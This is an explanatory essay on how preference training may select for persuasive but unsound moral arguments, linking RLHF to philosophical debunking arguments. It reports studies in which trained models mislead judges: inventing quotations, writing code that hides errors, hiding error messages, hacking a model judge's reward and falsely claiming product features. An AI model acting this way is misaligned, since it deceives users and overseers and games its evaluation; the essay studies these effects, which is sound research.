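# Preference training, persuasive justifications and the moral reasoning of language models

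## What are preference training and debunking arguments?

A language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. AI assistants are language models that have gone through several rounds of training. In some of those rounds, called preference training, a person or another model judges which answers are better, and the training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Preference training covers moral questions as well as practical ones. When someone asks a model whether it is wrong to read a teenager's diary, the model gives a verdict and usually some reasons, and the preferences of earlier judges have influenced both.

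Philosophers have argued for some time about a similar situation in humans. Natural selection influenced what people find right and wrong, and it favoured whatever helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not it was true. A debunking argument starts from a causal history like this one and concludes that the resulting beliefs lack justification. Whether such an argument works against a trained model's moral reasoning depends on the details of the training and on exactly what the philosophers claim.

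### Training on a judge's preferences

Preference training starts with a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of web pages and other writing. Such a model can continue almost any passage, but predicting text is a different task from helping someone. Developers therefore turned to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the form of preference training in which the preferences come from people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps OpenAI used to turn its pretrained model GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT.

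OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those examples. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser.

Since people cannot rank every answer a model will ever give, the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer the contractors would prefer. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training adjusts these numbers until the difference between two scores, d, fits the contractors' choices according to the formula

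P(the first answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each an even chance of winning. If the first answer scores one point higher, its chance is about 73%, and with a two-point lead it is about 88%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes this way of learning a reward as current standard practice. The formula has no term for truth, which affects an answer's score only so far as the judges notice and prefer it.

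The last step is reinforcement. The model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. No person reads these answers. A penalty for drifting too far from the earlier, imitation-trained model limits how much the training can exploit the reward model's mistakes. Developers can then collect new comparisons of the improved model's answers and repeat the process.

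Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. Accuracy also improved. On tasks where an answer should contain only information from the supplied text, the rate of invented information was 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-3. RLHF therefore taught the model more than flattery. Still, the contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons. The team also had them prioritize helpfulness to the user when judging answers for training, and truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues say that the method fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and do not claim that it captures "human values" in any broader sense.

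The judge can also be a model. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic replaced the people who judged which answers were harmful with a model that applied a constitution, a written list of principles. They began with an assistant that had been trained, using human feedback, only to be helpful. When asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The researchers then told it to criticise its answer, and it wrote that getting into the wifi would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When told to rewrite the answer, it advised against doing so at all. The researchers repeated this process with many prompts, choosing principles from the constitution at random, and trained a pretrained model on the final revisions.

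A second stage followed the pattern of RLHF. The newly trained model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a judging model answered a multiple-choice question about which was better according to a given principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and on human comparisons for helpfulness, then used its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning. The constitution had about ten principles, which the researchers admit they chose in a fairly ad hoc way. This kind of judge is consistent, but *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) notes that if the principles are flawed, the training will instil the flaws just as consistently.

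In Anthropic's earlier work, crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to objectionable requests, and the assistant became evasive. Partly for this reason, Bai and colleagues designed their method to produce an assistant that would explain its objections instead. Their training therefore rewards the assistant both for refusing the right things and for giving whatever kind of moral reasons the judge rates more highly.

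Many models also produce written reasoning, or a chain of thought, before they answer, and it matters a good deal whether the judge gets to see it. Suppose the judge sees the reasoning and the answer together, as one response. Then the score covers both, and training favours reasoning that reads well to the judge. If the judge sees only the answer, fine phrasing in the reasoning earns nothing by itself. The reasoning does not escape the training, however, because reinforcement normally makes the whole sequence of text more probable, including the part the judge never saw. Lines of thought that tend to end in approved answers become more common. In the diary case, if judges dislike answers that blame parents, a model trained in this second way has no incentive to reason eloquently, but it does have one to reason towards acquittal. (The judging model can write out reasoning of its own as well.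 Bai and colleagues found that this made larger models better at picking the right answer on a set of 438 test comparisons.)

For some tasks, a program can check the answer by running code against tests or passing a proof to a proof checker, so the reward depends on whether the answer is correct, not on anyone's opinion of it. Shapira and colleagues point out that if such a reward favours wrong answers, it has been specified incorrectly, whereas a reward that does so in preference training may accurately reflect what the judges liked.

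### Debunking a belief by its cause

Nobody has a checker like that for moral questions. We can instead ask where a moral belief came from and whether a belief with that origin deserves trust.

The philosopher Richard Joyce illustrated the idea in 2006 with an example that Sinclair examines at length in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*. In the example, you discover that someone once slipped you a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. This does not show that your belief is false. But the pill would have given you the same belief however the battle had gone, so your having the belief is no longer evidence of who won. Joyce puts the belief on "the dubious list", where it stays until you find historical evidence for it.

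Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, retell the story with a pill about baobab trees. They call the discovery an undercutting defeater, the technical term for something that removes the support for a belief without supporting the opposite belief. A reliable eyewitness's testimony that Napoleon had won would be different, because it would be evidence that he did.

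Joyce also describes a subtler pill that disposes you to form beliefs about Napoleon in general, while random triggers in your surroundings determine which beliefs you form. The pill doesn't implant any particular opinion, but Joyce thinks all your opinions about Napoleon are now suspect.

Evolutionary debunking arguments put natural selection in the place of the pill. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives them a common form, which for moral beliefs comes to this:

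- **Causal premise:** evolutionary history explains why people have the moral beliefs they have.
- **Epistemic premise:** evolution does not track moral truth.
- **Conclusion:** people's moral beliefs are not justified.

The argument depends heavily on the epistemic premise, because an evolutionary origin does not by itself undermine a belief. Human eyesight also evolved, but seeing boulders helped our ancestors largely because it let them know where the boulders were, so the explanation of why people believe in boulders includes the boulders. Joyce thinks the capacity for moral judgment is different, because it spread by making people cooperate and could have done that whether or not any moral judgment was true.

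Joyce's causal premise concerns the capacity to make moral judgments at all. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, focuses more on their content. A creature that took kinship as a reason to harm someone would leave few descendants, and people across cultures do tend to think they owe more to their own children than to strangers. Street argues that selection worked mainly on cruder tendencies, such as a bird's urge to feed its young, and that these tendencies influenced the judgments people make on reflection. If humans had evolved to live more like lions or social insects, their considered values would also have been different.

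Street then poses a dilemma for the moral realist, who holds that some moral truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes. The realist can say that natural selection was unrelated to those truths. In that case, our moral beliefs would be true only by luck, as if we had set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides steer us there. Or the realist can say that grasping moral truths helped our ancestors survive. That is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks a simpler one is better, namely that judging that one should help those who help you promoted survival through the behaviour it caused, whether or not the judgement was true.

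Joyce accepts that moral beliefs are unjustified and suggests that people might keep moral talk as a useful fiction. Street finds this scepticism implausible and rejects realism instead, because it is easy to explain how people could know moral truths that depend on their own attitudes.

Both premises have critics. Levy and Levy (2020), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, doubt the particular evolutionary hypotheses that Street and Joyce rely on. Kahane is less troubled by this, because the argument needs only some off-track story to be likely, and random genetic drift would be no better than selection at finding moral truth. The epistemic premise is ambiguous, because "does not track" can mean two things. In the weak sense, one can explain a belief without mentioning that it is true. In the strong sense, the process would have produced the belief even if it were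 false, as the pill would. Sinclair shows that the weak sense does not imply the strong one. Suppose Jones tortures someone, and you judge this wrong because of an evolved moral capacity and the agony you see. This explains your judgement without mentioning that the act is wrong. But if the agony makes the act wrong, then had the act not been wrong, there would have been no agony, and you would not have judged it wrong.

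Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, thinks Sinclair is not entitled to assume that agony makes acts wrong, and compares the case to a drug that impairs mathematical reasoning. Someone who learns that they have taken the drug may consult what they know about pharmacology, but they cannot reassure themselves by doing some sums and finding that the answers look right. Similarly, Koon argues, a person whose moral capacity is in doubt may not use its output to show that it is reliable. Sinclair replies to this sort of worry that the debunker is the one making the argument, and so has to show that moral beliefs are insensitive to the truth before anyone needs to defend them. Much of the later dispute depends on which of them is right.

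Debunking arguments also differ in scope. A local argument challenges only some moral beliefs. Joshua Greene and Peter Singer, for example, consider the common intuition that one may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but may not push a man into its path to save the five. Greene suggests that people evolved an aversion to close-range violence, which is ancient, but not to remote killing, which is recent. Singer adds that the age of a method of killing has no moral importance, and both conclude that the intuition is a poor guide.

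A global argument, like Joyce's or Street's, applies to every moral belief, so it leaves no trusted ones for correcting the rest. Dale and Saad consider the global kind arguably the least plausible. Kahane worries that local arguments are hard to keep local, because if evolution explains why people neglect distant strangers, it also explains why they care about anyone. But Kahane also observes that evolution has probably influenced some moral beliefs much more than others, and that where people can roughly tell which, it is sensible to lower their confidence in proportion.

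An obvious objection is that people reason about the values they inherit instead of simply keeping them, and some philosophers hold that the capacity to reason tracks truth even where instinct does not. Street answers that moral reflection always tests some value judgments against others, so if the original judgments are contaminated, the tools of reflection are too.

The worry about the tools of reasoning applies directly to language models. A person who learns that a pill caused their belief about Napoleon can go to a library and weigh the evidence with abilities the pill didn't affect. But preference training shapes both how a model argues and the verdicts it gives, according to what judges approve. A model that checked its moral views by reasoning would be using a capacity that the same training had helped select, which raises the question of whether that capacity is still evidence of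 moral truth.

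## How could rewarding approval select for convincing but unsound arguments?

Suppose a parent asks a model whether it is all right to read their teenager's diary, and the answer is yes. The justification is that parents are responsible for their children's safety and responsible people gather all the information they can, so a responsible parent reads the diary. The argument is tidy, and many worried parents would be glad to hear it. But responsible people do not gather all the information they can; a good employer, for example, does not read the staff's private letters.

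A sound argument has true premises and a conclusion that follows from them. The diary argument is therefore unsound, even if reading the diary turns out to be fine. Whether preference training makes such arguments more common depends on how judges respond to them and how training turns those responses into a reward.

### Correctness, approval and score

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between correctness, approval and the score. Developers ultimately want correctness. In practice, people's ratings express approval, usually after a few minutes' thought. An automatic substitute for those people, typically a reward model, produces the score, and reinforcement acts only on that score.

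Judges miss things, so what they approve of can differ from what is correct. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses judges who see only part of what a model did. In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide its error messages. Training teaches the assistant to hide them if the judge takes a log without errors as a good sign, but not if the judge is suspicious enough of such a log.

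Lang and colleagues prove that when training for such a judge leads away from the best behaviour, the assistant shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. In deceptive inflation, the assistant gains approval by making the judge overrate its work. In overjustification, it does worse work to stop the judge from underrating it, like a student who spends a whole meeting with a supervisor going over last week's work and has no time left to plan the next week's. Moral arguments can also leave things out without the judge noticing. A hurried judge may not see, for example, that the diary argument omits the teenager's trust.

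The score can also differ from human approval. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), language models acting as evaluators favoured sycophantic answers about 75 to 85% of the time, while people favoured them about half the time.

According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the effect of judges' independent errors shrinks when developers combine many ratings, but a systematic shift can persist into the reward model and then into the trained model. For example, if some contractors misread an argument in its favour and as many misread it the other way, their errors roughly cancel, but if nearly all of them overlook the same false premise, more ratings will only reinforce that mistake in the reward model.

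Contractors may not have a settled opinion to record. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people often construct their preferences on the spot, influenced by framing and context. Someone who has never thought about whether a parent should read a teenager's diary might side with the parent if the question mentions safety, and with the teenager if it mentions privacy.

In some cases, approval might help determine what is correct. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes between annotators who extend the designers' own judgments, those who provide evidence, and those who exercise legitimate authority. If the public has the authority to decide whether assistants should take sides in political controversies, its approval partly determines the right policy. But approval can't make a conclusion follow from premises that don't support it, so the public could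 still approve of an unsound argument for that policy.

### Good looks and welcome conclusions

A judge can prefer an argument because it looks well reasoned or because the judge likes its conclusion. These are separate selection pressures, but the reward model combines them into one score.

Psychologists have long studied belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* explains it with an example that uses a made-up word, "vons". If no ice creams are vons and some vons are hot, it does not follow that some ice creams are not hot. That conclusion is believable, but the premises are consistent with all ice creams being hot. In a classic experiment described in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

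Something similar happens with political and moral topics. In *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen (2024) had 1,325 Finns rate short fallacies about euthanasia, immigration and other contested issues. They told participants to be objective and to consider only how well each claim was justified. On a five-point scale, participants gave fallacies an average of 2.63 when the claims fitted their attitudes and 1.98 when they did not. Both averages are below the midpoint, so participants tended to see the arguments as weak. But preference training compares responses, so it can still reward a bad argument if raters prefer it to the alternative.

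No sound argument has a false conclusion, so judges who reward a false verdict also reward unsound reasoning, however carefully they read. Pressure on appearance can favour an impressive but unsound argument over a plainer sound one, even when the verdict is true.

### How reward changes the mix of arguments

None of this yet shows how much a preference among judges will change a model. Shapira and colleagues answer that question for an idealised version of reinforcement. They call the model's probabilities for its possible answers its policy. Training seeks the policy with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy, which is the one the model had before this stage. The best compromise has an exact formula:

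π\*(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(βr(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt and y is a possible answer. The model gives that answer with probability π_base(y | x) before reinforcement and π\*(y | x) afterwards. The reward model's score is r(x, y). β measures the optimization pressure, so a larger β means a weaker penalty and a bigger move towards high-scoring answers. exp(βr) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power βr. Z(x) is the average of exp(βr) over the base policy's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

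Training multiplies each answer's probability by a weight that grows with its score, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. At β = 1, if one answer scores a point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 2.7. An answer that the base policy would never give still has a probability of zero after training.

Now take any feature of answers and call its amount g. Shapira and colleagues' first theorem is that

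average g after training − average g before = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z(x).

Cov is the covariance over the base policy's answers. It is positive if answers with more of the feature tend to have larger weights, and negative if they tend to have smaller ones. Since Z(x) is always positive, a feature becomes more common exactly when it covaries positively with the weight, even if it isn't the reason for the high scores.

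Shapira and colleagues use the theorem to study sycophancy, but their proof works for any feature g whose values stay within fixed limits. They do not apply it to unsound moral arguments. Doing so requires setting g to 1 for an unsound argument and 0 for a sound one, which assumes that each argument is in fact either sound or unsound, even if no judge can tell which.

With only two groups, the theorem becomes

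change in the unsound share = p₁p₀(m₁ − m₀) / Z(x),

where p₁ and p₀ are the shares of unsound and sound arguments under the base policy, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights in each group. Suppose 30% of a model's arguments on some question are polished but unsound and score 1, while the other 70% are sound and score 0. At β = 1 the unsound arguments have a weight of 2.718 and the sound ones a weight of 1. The unsound share is then 0.3 × 2.718 divided by (0.3 × 2.718 + 0.7 × 1), which is 54%. Other cases work the same way:

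| Score of unsound arguments | Score of sound arguments | Unsound share before training | At β = 1 | At β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30% | 54% | 76% |
| 0 | 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 0 | 1 | 30% | 14% | 5% |

A one-point lead is not an extreme assumption, since judges need only choose the unsound argument about 73% of the time to produce it.

In the middle row, the judges cannot tell sound arguments from unsound ones, and nothing else about the two groups affects the scores, so training does not change the proportion of sound arguments. The model may become more fluent and agreeable while its reasoning gets neither better nor worse. For the arguments to get worse, something the judges like has to be more common among the unsound ones. Confidence could be such a trait, if careless arguments leave out the qualifications that careful ones need. But the traits judges like could also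 be more common among sound arguments, if clear thinking produces clear prose, and InstructGPT did invent less information than GPT-3.

When optimization is weak (small β), exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so the unsound share changes by about β × p₁p₀ × (the average score of unsound arguments minus the average score of sound ones). The direction of the change depends only on which kind of argument scores higher on average. With the scores in the table's first row and β = 0.1, the change is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 1, or about two percentage points. If the base policy almost always argues soundly, p₁p₀ is small and training changes the unsound share very little.

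However, a group of arguments can win most comparisons and still have the lower average score. Suppose four-fifths of the unsound arguments beat sound ones 73% of the time, and the rest are so clumsy that they lose more than 99% of the time. Unsound arguments then win about 59% of comparisons overall. But the clumsy ones score about five points below the sound arguments, which pulls the average for unsound arguments below the average for sound ones.

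Under strong optimization, average scores can be a poor guide because the exponential weight greatly magnifies the highest scores. Shapira and colleagues show that a few extreme scores can reverse the direction of the change. For example, suppose every sound argument scores 1, 99% of unsound arguments score 0, and the remaining 1% are so persuasive that they score 5. Judges in this example score sound arguments higher on average. At β = 1 the unsound share falls slightly, from 30% to 28%, but at β = 2 it rises to 93%. A real training run might never sample such rare arguments, but the idealised one includes them all.

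The formula also assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimization. Shapira and colleagues therefore tested its direction on real reward models, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40% of questions, the endorsements scored higher on average. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. On questions where endorsement had the higher average, choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common, and on the others it made sycophancy rarer. (They also derive a correction to the reward that would stop the increase, provided that something can reliably detect the agreement.)

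Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a closely related covariance law for each step of training, without assuming that training reaches its ideal end point. They point out that this law is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. The same equation therefore describes selection in both training and evolution, and in both a trait can spread because it accompanies success, even if it doesn't contribute to that success.

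Soubki and colleagues demonstrated this by training a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. When they were right a quarter of the time or less, which with four options is no better than guessing, it ignored them. The reward did not depend on deference, but deferring had often led to the right answer. The equation accounts for such changes only after the fact, so a developer cannot use it to predict which habits of argument will spread.

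### The missing answer key

In arithmetic, a researcher can discover such a problem by checking the answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a model on school mathematics problems, with the model itself judging whether its answers were right. Zhou made it answer without written reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. During training, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while actual accuracy stayed at about 20%. The judge's verdicts alone would have suggested that the model was improving, but Zhou also had an answer key that neither the model nor the judge could access. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the key, the inflation disappeared and accuracy rose by about three percentage points.

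Wen and colleagues likewise measured the gap between approval and correctness only on reading-comprehension and programming tasks, where a computer can check each answer against a known standard. Moral arguments can be checked only in part. Logicians can test whether a conclusion follows once someone has stated the argument precisely, and evidence can refute a factual premise, such as a claim that teenagers whose parents read their diaries are safer. But moral arguments usually aren't stated precisely, and most also need a moral premise, which is often what people disagree about. Marin and colleagues note that informal reasoning has no standard as strict as formal validity, and that whether an appeal to authority is a fallacy depends on the authority and the situation.

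Researchers who evaluate moral reasoning therefore tend to use approval in place of an answer key. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) describes a benchmark with questions such as whether it is worse to tell a classmate that she seems to have gained weight or to stare at a disfigured woman in the street. Its "ground truth" is human consensus. In *EvalMORAAL* (2025), one measure of a model's moral reasoning is how often other models find it coherent. These methods can show that a model disagrees with people or with other models, but because they count approval as success, they cannot show when people approve of a bad argument.

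A better judge is a natural substitute, but it has the same limitation. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies tasks without checkable answers and uses a "gold-standard" judge to assess the results. Models trained with ordinary judges scored increasingly well with those judges but began to score worse with the gold-standard judge. Models trained with judges that reason before deciding did very well with the gold-standard judge. Their answers may have been better, or the models may have learned to convince a more demanding reader. On a moral question, there would be no answer key to show which.

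*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compares the reasons that people and models give for their moral judgments, without treating the human majority view as ground truth. People and models often reach the same verdict for different reasons. When someone offers a weak excuse for neglecting a duty, for instance, people frequently call the excuse irrelevant, while models tend to call the situation morally wrong. Counting matching verdicts would miss such differences, but comparing reasons does not establish whose reasons are sound.

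Zhou's remedy shows why an answer key matters. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the model's, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when it was only told to recompute the solution. This works because a judge that accepts only answers matching its own will approve a mistake only if it has made the same one. Its rate of false approvals therefore cannot exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% in Zhou's experiment. A moral judge could also decide about the diary before reading the model's argument, which would give polished prose less chance to sway it. But it would then be rewarding agreement with its own verdict, which is the most direct form of the pressure towards acceptable conclusions. Without an answer key, nobody could measure how often that verdict was wrong.

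## Has preference training been shown to make wrong answers more convincing?

Several experiments have shown that preference training can make wrong answers more convincing, although a flaw in the best-known one limits what it can show. The experiments cover reading comprehension, programming, mathematics and product recommendations, where researchers have an answer key. Applying the results to moral arguments requires a further inference.

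### Three minutes to check an answer

Wen and colleagues ran the most direct test on people. Their reading task came from QuALITY, a collection of questions about long passages, which average about 5,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes). The model had to choose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. Their programming task came from APPS, a set of difficult coding problems. A program counted as correct if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

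The researchers used two small models with about 7 billion parameters each, Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. After the usual imitation stage, they applied reinforcement learning with one of three rewards. For reading, a task-specific reward model was trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments for similar questions. A general reward model was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts.

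The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a third reward model. In a pilot study, people usually checked a program by running two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. The correlation between this reward and the evaluators' judgments was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 among the evaluators themselves.

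People then judged answers from before and after the reinforcement without knowing which were which. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each reading answer with the passage in front of them. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

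| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in correctness do not affect the comparison. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They tried at least as hard with the trained model, using their full three minutes on the reading answers in both cases and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of individual evaluators, depending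 on the setting, so a few easily misled people do not explain the result.

The reading model invented evidence even before reinforcement learning, but some of it was irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, its inventions were more convincing. On a question about open-access publishing, it defended the wrong option with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, which persuaded an evaluator. Its causal fallacies also became subtler, and it argued for the same option throughout, whereas the earlier model sometimes began by defending one option and finished by defending the other.

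After training, the model's programs became harder to read. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test that an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clearer layout let evaluators find the mistake.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than it did with the imperfect reward. On the reading task, the explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. The persuasive errors therefore seem to have come from the imperfect reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

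### What the reward model could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on the reading experiment but ended up disputing it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. Using the original code and the general reward model, they reproduced the part of the result that was measured automatically, with reward rising while accuracy fell. But their trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others.

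This led them to examine the code, which kept only the first 482 tokens of each story. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to compare the full and shortened versions, and it found that about 87% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, so it could not distinguish a real quotation from an invented one. In most cases the model being trained could only guess, and the reward model could not reward it for guessing correctly, so training could improve little besides persuasiveness.

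Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. This required a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, which can process longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy now rose along with the reward, to about 70%. (They put the starting point at 49% in one place and 36% in another.)

In a further test, they removed the story text again but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text alone was therefore not enough to cause the original decline, although their summary attributes the decline entirely to it. The choice of model or the wording of the instructions must also have mattered. The rise in reward while accuracy stayed near chance is also close to Wen and colleagues' finding that approval increased but correctness did not.

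The critique covers only one of the three settings and used no human evaluators. It shows that a model with the full text learns to answer correctly more often, but people might still find the model's remaining mistakes more convincing than before.

The programming result is less affected. The training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment, and they say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they dispute that this experiment shows the incentive at work in a standard training process.

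Replying in the forum version of the critique, Wen and colleagues point out that they never instructed the models to deceive or directly rewarded deception. They say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to represent people who have no time to check a long article, and that many companies' training code shortens texts. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions neither choice, and that judges in the earlier studies it drew on had help that this reward model lacked, such as a tool for verifying quotations.

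The critics are right that readers of the original paper would have assumed the judge could see the story. The experiment still shows that training a model to score well with a judge that cannot see the story can teach it arguments that also convince people who have the story and three minutes to consult it.

### Is a judge who cannot check the normal case for moral arguments?

A person rating a model's advice about the diary sees only the parent's message and the reply. The rater does not know the teenager, or whether the parent made a promise never to look and didn't mention it. If the reply mentions research showing that teenagers are safer when their parents monitor them, the rater would have to look it up. The rater is therefore in much the same position as the reward model that did not have the story.

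Chandna and colleagues could fix their experiment by restoring the text needed to answer each question. A developer could similarly give raters more facts about the family and more time to look up research. But part of the gap would remain, because no document settles whether a parent's worry outweighs a teenager's privacy.

Raters' standards may also be inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that discarding the ratings of highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority judgment of harmfulness on 18.6% of prompts.

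On the other hand, the faults in a moral argument are often visible in the argument itself. A rater can spot the false premise in the diary argument, for example, without any further documents. In the flawed experiment, the model usually lacked the text it needed to find the right answer, but a model giving moral advice normally has at least as much information as the rater. It can therefore produce a sound argument, which a careful rater can reward.

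The flawed experiment is therefore a reasonable guide to moral arguments that depend on facts the rater can't verify, but a poorer guide to arguments whose mistakes a careful reader could find.

### Judges who could find the mistake

A mathematics problem contains all the information needed to solve it, so it can be used to test whether having that information protects a judge from convincing wrong answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each problem and the visible solution, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The reward was the share of favourable votes.

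During training, the model's accuracy on held-out mathematics problems first rose to about 73%, then fell while the reward kept rising. As accuracy fell, the judge's votes also became less reliable indicators of correctness, even though the judge could solve about two-thirds of these problems by itself. So a model can learn to mislead a judge that sees the whole question.

Kenton and colleagues then added a critic. The same model learned both to write solutions and to argue against them, and the judge read the criticism before voting. Accuracy peaked at about 75% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training that rewarded correct answers directly reached about 77%.

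But the critic was also being trained to win the judge's approval. In early runs without a word limit, its criticisms grew much longer and it won almost every time, because the judge tended to favour length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake, which might matter more in moral debate than in mathematics.

In Zhou's experiment with school mathematics, the judge used in training came to approve more of the model's answers, though they were no more accurate. Judges from two other model families, which had played no part in the training, also accepted more of the wrong answers than before. Even a panel of three judges that had to be unanimous accepted 55% of them, up from 44%. The wrong answers that the original judge accepted were on average shorter than before and neatly structured, so length does not explain their success.

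Zhou also derives a limit on how far a judge can overestimate a model. Let a be the model's accuracy and f the share of its wrong answers that the judge accepts. If the judge accepts every correct answer, its approval rate is

a + (1 − a)f.

Approval can therefore exceed accuracy by at most (1 − a)f, and so never by more than 1 − a. A model that is right 20% of the time can be overrated by up to 80 percentage points, but one that is right 90% of the time by no more than 10. When Zhou let models write out their reasoning, the models were right 76 to 88% of the time, and approval exceeded accuracy by only about 9 to 13 points. Yet in one of these tests the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers. A capable model may rarely mislead its judge because it is rarely wrong, even if its mistakes are hard to spot. There is no agreed value of a for moral questions, so the limit does little to rule out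 a large gap between approval and accuracy.

Zhou and Kenton et al. used models as judges, and people may be misled by different things. These results therefore apply most directly to methods such as Constitutional AI, in which the judge is also a model.

### Feedback from users

Most of the rewards discussed so far represent the judgments of annotators, whose job is to assess answers. Developers can also train on feedback from ordinary users, such as a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation. Chatbot Arena falls between the two, because its raters choose their own prompts. Chandna and colleagues consider the difference between annotators and users important, and say that optimizing for users' feedback has already led to misleading behaviour in products.

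Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied this kind of feedback in a simulated shop. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard for its truth. A Llama-3-8B assistant had information about several products' features, while the customer could see only the prices. When the information showed that a product lacked the feature the customer wanted, the assistant claimed that the product had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. When the information didn't mention the feature, such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. More than 80% of the trained assistant's responses received the top satisfaction rating.

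The researchers call this training RLHF, but the feedback came from a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, rather than from people. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, explains that this model played the customer and chose between two conversations. The results therefore concern simulated users who rated the service before finding out whether the product suited them.

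To find out whether the assistant had become confused about the products, Liang and colleagues compared two things. They used multiple-choice questions to measure the probability that the model gave to a statement, then recorded whether it asserted that statement to the customer. Their "Bullshit Index" is

1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between the probability and the assertion. An index near 1 means that what the model asserts has almost nothing to do with what it rates as probable. An index near 0 means that the two are closely connected, although a model that systematically asserted the opposite would also score near 0. Training raised the index by about 0.29. Liang and colleagues conclude that the assistant had not so much lost track of the truth as stopped reporting it.

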